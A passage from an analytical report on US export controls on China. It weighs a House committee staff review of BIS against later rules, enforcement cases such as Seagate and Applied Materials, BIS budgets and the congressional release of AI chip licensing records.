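### The 50 percent rule lasts six weeks

BIS adopted the staff's minimum proposal on September 30, 2025, by publishing what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to firms they own at least half of. On November 10, BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, exporters can therefore again treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company.

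BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected it with the truce between Washington and Beijing. On November 9, China likewise extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, and its commerce ministry cited the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

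The Biden administration had made a trade of this kind on a smaller scale. In November 2023 it removed the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science, which had been listed for abuses against Uyghurs, from the Entity List to get China's help against fentanyl. Kendler told angry Republicans that "sometimes, we make tradeoffs to protect our national security". Diplomacy explains both retreats better than BIS's closeness to business, which the staff had blamed for the bureau's weakness.

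The Affiliates Rule is hard to credit to the review because BIS issued the rule almost two years later, under a different administration, and could have copied the Treasury's rule without prompting from McCaul.

### Chips that nobody exports

The staff also noticed that companies on the Entity List could rent access to advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. SenseTime and iFlytek, two listed AI companies, were reportedly doing so through cloud providers. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The staff wanted BIS to require licenses for cloud services and to prohibit them for companies on the Entity List.

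In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS eventually addressed the problem by controlling the chips themselves. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its operator needs a license. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

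The rule covers more companies than the staff advised, since it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List. It is otherwise milder, because BIS will review applications case by case and exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The threshold is a total processing performance (BIS's measure for rating chips) of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a large customer across them. But a listed company can still rent a few hundred advanced chips without triggering the new requirement.

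BIS also imposed a license requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies there. It warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. This is nearly the reverse of Wolf's earlier recommendation to win partners over with lower trade barriers and better access to the American market.

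The review's influence on this rule is doubtful, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". Neither his statement nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement mentioned the review. McCaul's staff had identified the problem three years earlier, but other events seem to have prompted the rule.

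### Military buyers, research and standards

The staff recommended a serious review of EAR99, the category for items not on the Commerce Control List. The chip rules had already moved some sophisticated products onto the list, but only in one industry. Finding those in other industries would take many more engineers, which is partly why Wolf emphasized staffing so heavily.

BIS also had a separate rule for military buyers, which was much weaker for China than for Russia. Exporters needed a license to sell anything subject to the EAR to a Russian military user, but they needed one for a Chinese military user only if the item was on a specific list. BIS named just 71 Chinese entities as military end users. The staff wanted BIS to borrow from section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act, which also covers nominally private companies that contribute to military-civil fusion. In July 2024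 BIS proposed extending the China rule to all items subject to the EAR, which would have removed the main difference from the Russia rule.

The staff recommended finding such companies with commercial software that traces their ownership and military links. Kharon, a data firm, said it had identified tens of thousands of Chinese entities that might meet the military end-user criteria. Wolf also favored commercial data, but warned that more of it would only add to the workload unless BIS hired people who could analyze it. He told the subcommittee that BIS couldn't properly evaluate whether any of its existing controls worked.

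The advice on fundamental research was mainly for the White House. Under a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of such research generally remain unrestricted. The staff thought this had become a loophole. In one case, the National Science Foundation had indirectly funded work that involved a company or institute on the Entity List, and the American grantee replied that the list did not apply to fundamental research. Nikakhtar argued that the mere possibility of publication should not exempt research from controls. Still, anyone in China can read published results, so tighter rules would mostly affect the unpublished know-how that collaborators share during the research.

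BIS created the last loophole the staff identified in September 2022, when it allowed American companies to share certain technology with listed companies, without a license, while developing technical standards. The staff feared that companies could describe almost any exchange as standards work, and asked for a tighter definition. They did not discuss the risk of making it too tight. If American engineers can't talk to Huawei's at a standards meeting, Chinese companies may write the standard without them.

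## Enforcement, money and what Congress is allowed to see

BIS investigates violations of its own rules, and according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, no other export-control agency in the world has that power. The committee's staff thought BIS investigated slowly and settled cases for too little. They gave good examples but left out changes the bureau had already made.

### From an inspection to a penalty

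A case can begin with an end-use check, a bank's report of a suspicious payment, a tip from a competitor or a confession by the exporter. BIS agents then investigate, often alongside the FBI or Homeland Security. In an administrative case, BIS sends the company a proposed charging letter and usually negotiates a settlement. BIS can fine the company or ban it from exporting without proving that anyone knew the sale was illegal. In a criminal case, the Justice Department has to prove that the violation was willful, meaning roughly that the accused knew they were breaking the law.

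The staff exaggerated in calling this standard "nearly insurmountable" when they asked Congress to write a new one. In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, Axelrod (2023) told the House about a NASA contractor's employee who had knowingly helped send aeronautics software to Beihang University, a Beijing university on the Entity List. The man pleaded guilty and got 20 months in prison. But willfulness is much harder to prove against a company whose lawyers have read a complicated rule in its favor. Some observers told the staff that the new rules' complexity made prosecutions harder, but it is also a reason not to imprison people for misreading them.

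### Fifty-five checks a year

BIS inspects exports in China under a classified 2004 agreement with the Chinese government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff wrote that it permits only one full-time American inspector, though they also mentioned two. In other countries, officers can generally check an item for up to five years after it ships. In China they must request a check within 180 days, the government can refuse, and the visit may come more than 100 days after the request. The staff wanted inspections within 24 hours, because a company with three months' warning has time to hide a violation.

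From 2016 to 2021, American officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licenses were active. That is about 1.4%, and the January 2024 version of the review correctly has "less than 1.5 percent". Xie (2023) quoted the December 2023 version as "less than 0.01%" in the Voice of America article *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*. That would mean fewer than one check every two years, so somebody had probably written the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.

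Even the correct figure is only a rough guide. Over the usual four-year term, a license had perhaps a 5.5% chance of being checked, assuming BIS never checked the same one twice. But some of the 55 checks took place before BIS granted a license, so they verified nothing about shipped goods. BIS also chooses its targets, and a few well-chosen inspections can be more useful than many random ones.

Axelrod's testimony was more damaging to the bureau than the staff's account, whose average did not show that the checks had stopped. He said China had not allowed a single check in the more than two years before October 2022. If so, nearly all of the roughly 330 checks in the staff's six-year period took place before the fall of 2020, at a rate of about 70 a year. The pandemic may explain part of the gap, but the effect on exporters and their customers was the same.

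On October 7, 2022, Axelrod gave foreign governments 60 days from a request to allow a check on a company. If a government missed the deadline, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export to that company. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. Axelrod credited the policy with more than 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, the most ever. Kurland (2024) testified that BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 because of delayed checks. The January version of the review appeared three weeks after Axelrod's testimony, but its figures stopped at 2021.

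The 130 checks amounted to only about 3% of the active licenses, even though they included a backlog of more than two years. The deadline also didn't change the 180-day limit, and 60 days is still a long warning. Other ways of learning about Chinese buyers were disappearing at the same time. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies for clients, and that year they also restricted foreign access to corporate registration databases.

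The staff recommended that Commerce either renegotiate the 2004 agreement or restrict exports to China further. Axelrod's policy was a mild form of the second option, since it penalized only the companies that BIS couldn't inspect. The Trump administration has put more emphasis on money and manpower. Peters (2026), Axelrod's successor as head of enforcement, asked a House subcommittee in February 2026 for more resources and higher fines but did not mention the agreement. At the same hearing, Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that BIS had only 11 officers conducting checks overseas. The bureau's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 40 such officers, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. These officers could do a lot in the countries through which smugglers send goods to China, but much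 less in China if the old limit on inspectors still applies.

### Was $300 million enough for Seagate?

Seagate, which makes hard drives, said publicly in September 2020 that it was still selling to Huawei and didn't believe it needed a license. BIS's August 2020 rule on foreign-made products for Huawei had just taken effect, and Seagate's competitor Western Digital had stopped its shipments. In October 2021, a Senate committee report accused Seagate of violating the rule. Seagate disclosed a proposed charging letter from BIS in August 2022, and in April 2023 BIS fined the company $300 million.

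The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff considered this a slow response to something Seagate had announced itself. The fine was also less than 30% of the more than $1 billion in illegal sales, and Seagate could pay it at $15 million a quarter over five years. Some observers told the staff that fines this low might encourage companies to break the rules and bargain later.

BIS called Seagate's fine the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. Axelrod stressed that Seagate was the first company penalized under the new Huawei rule and that it had to admit the facts, because BIS had stopped letting companies settle without admitting or denying the charges. BIS also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it, and can put it into effect if Seagate breaks important terms of the settlement. That threat may well matter more than the fine to a company that sells all over the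 world.

Profit is a better comparison for the fine than sales, which the staff used, because profit is what tempts a company. If Seagate made 15% on $1 billion of sales, its profit was $150 million, and the $300 million fine was twice that. Breaking the rule would then pay only if the company thought its chance of being caught was below one half. Given how rarely BIS could inspect anything in China, many companies might have thought so. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, or $2 billion in this example, which would lower that threshold to 7.5%. BIS therefore already had the power to deter such sales much more strongly, but it chose to settle for a far smaller fine.

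### SMIC, Synopsys and the later fines

The staff were angrier about cases in which BIS had done nothing visible. SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips, which they thought "almost certainly required" American technology and should count as a violation. It is very plausible that the chips required American technology, but that wouldn't by itself make them a violation, because BIS had licensed many sales to SMIC, and the company also owned equipment from before its listing in December 2020. A better argument is that SMIC had reportedly made the processor in Huawei's newest phone, and the rule that Seagate broke could apply to such chips as well. Xie reported that Raimondo called the processor "deeply concerning" and promised the strongest possible action. But BIS would have had to establish which machines SMIC used, and it could visit the factory only with Beijing's consent.

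BIS has since acted against one of SMIC's suppliers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026) says the company sent parts of ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a license. The announcement doesn't name the Chinese customer, but BIS's order identifies it as SMIC and lists 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022.

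The fine was the legal maximum, twice the $126 million value of the goods. The employees and executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company. This outcome is much closer to what the staff wanted than the Seagate settlement was, although it came more than three and a half years after the last shipment. The fine was also for shipping without a license, regardless of what SMIC then made with the machines.

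The staff's other example was Synopsys, the largest American supplier of chip-design software. Bloomberg reported in April 2022 that BIS was investigating whether the company had illegally supplied SMIC and Huawei, and BIS had announced nothing by the time of the review. BIS's silence doesn't prove neglect, since investigators sometimes find no violation. The large penalty in this industry came in 2025, when BIS fined Synopsys's main rival, Cadence Design Systems, $95 million for supplying companies on the Entity List. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge, so prosecutors can meet the willfulness standard even against a large company.

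The government has not treated every company this harshly. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei worth twice that amount (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Bosch therefore paid 50 cents for each dollar of goods, while Applied Materials paid two dollars. Bosch had cooperated with investigators and was the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Such leniency gives up some deterrence in exchange for information that BIS might never get from inspections.

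Since the review, officials have pressed for larger fines more than for a criminal standard that is easier to meet. Peters told the House that the maximum fine under ECRA was about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, compared with about $1.2 million per violation for weapons exports. The difference matters mainly for sales below $600,000, because twice the value of a larger sale already exceeds $1.2 million. Bills before Congress could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

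### Reform first, or money first

On December 2, 2023, five days before the review appeared, Raimondo complained that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier and said she wanted more money for it. Three days later, McCaul, Elise Stefanik, who chaired the House Republican Conference, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House's China committee, responded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Stefanik, Gallagher Call On Commerce to Strengthen Export Controls Before Congress* (2023). They insisted that Commerce make reforms before they would work with Raimondo on more funding. They argued that revoking Huawei's licenses or cutting off SMIC was a matter of "political will".

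Revoking a license costs little, but much of what the review asked for is expensive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff complained that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and a former official recalled a time when only one employee was proficient in Mandarin. At one point only one person could operate the system for publishing new rules. The staff also criticized the bureau's budget request for fiscal 2024 as too small for its problems, which is hard to reconcile with McCaul's refusal to discuss more money until BIS had reformed. Their criticism of the bureau's priorities was more convincing. Congress had given BIS an extra $22.1 million in 2022 for work arising from the war in Ukraine, and the staff saw no improvement in its language skills or technical expertise.

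The budget has grown since then, and a Republican administration has asked for most of the growth:

- **Fiscal 2025:** about $191 million, from which the administration cut $20 million in March 2025. The total follows from figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).
- **Fiscal 2026:** the administration requested $303 million, and Congress provided $235 million.
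- **Fiscal 2027:** the administration requested $450 million, of which about $255 million is for enforcement, according to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027 expect tougher export control enforcement*.

The latest request would pay for 1,077 positions. In December 2023 Xie had put the bureau's staff at just over 300.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Past figures seem to support him. Peters reported that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But the Cadence fine alone would be about a third of that total, and the next 290 agents may not find cases as large. Revenue is also an odd measure of success, since companies that obey the rules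 pay no fines.

The staff also wanted Congress to let BIS charge a modest fee for certain licenses, such as those for sales to adversarial countries or to companies on the Entity List, and spend the money on enforcement. This conflicts with their advice to refuse nearly all such licenses, because few companies would pay to apply for a license they expected to be refused. It would also tie part of the bureau's income to the trade it is supposed to restrict. The government's 25 percent share of Nvidia's H200 sales resembles a license fee, but it is much larger than the modest fee the staff proposed, and President Trump announced it without the change in the law that they had wanted.

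### What Congress gets to read

ECRA normally keeps licensing information confidential, but McCaul had the right to request it. In November 2020, he asked for every licensing decision on Chinese companies on the Entity List, with regular updates. In May 2021, BIS gave him data on only Huawei and SMIC. He received the next batch about 20 months later, on January 31, 2023, less than three weeks after he had renewed his requests as chairman.

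BIS mainly objected that the committee's figures were an arbitrary snapshot, but BIS had supplied an incomplete set of records, and fuller data would have been the best answer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff also argued for openness by citing speculation that Qualcomm alone had a license to sell 4G chips to Huawei. That would have given Qualcomm a monopoly by government decision, and Congress couldn't tell whether it was true.

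Other agencies may also have been uninformed about BIS's licensing decisions. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on particular exports without a new rule or an Entity List decision. The staff's sources alleged that BIS used such letters to keep technology controls out of the agreements the government negotiates when it reviews foreign investments, and then didn't tell the other agencies in those reviews whether it had granted the licenses. If that is right, the agencies could stop a Chinese company from getting a technology through an acquisition, and BIS could still license its export to that company. The staff didn't identify a case in which this happened.

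McCaul's review recommended regular reports to Congress on licensing decisions for companies on the Entity List. This became a legal requirement in August 2025 under the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which requires annual reports, with the first due within a year. Lawmakers of both parties still use the older power to request information. On July 23, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used it to demand documents from Kessler about a possible gap in the chip controls.

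The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026) reports that Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule that required chip manufacturers to presume that their advanced chips needed an export license unless they had carried out certain checks. But that rule depended on a worldwide license requirement in another Biden administration rule, which the Trump administration then said it would rescind and not enforce. Warren argued that this allowed manufacturers to supply unvetted middlemen again.

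Mast went further on November 19, 2026, and published licensing records himself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history and said Nvidia had asked to use possible fronts for chip smuggling to help with its sales.

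The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could also buy 75,000 AMD chips each, as could DiDi and Kuaishou. The repeated number suggests that BIS set a standard limit on what each buyer could get from each supplier, so a large company could double its total by buying from both. BIS approved about 26% of the chips requested, but some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused.

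Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that such a large share of the chips sent to China had gone to these companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated May 11. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been very few shipments, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped them. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals are still good evidence of what BIS was willing to let Chinese companies buy, and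 Commerce defended them as following its January 2026 rule.
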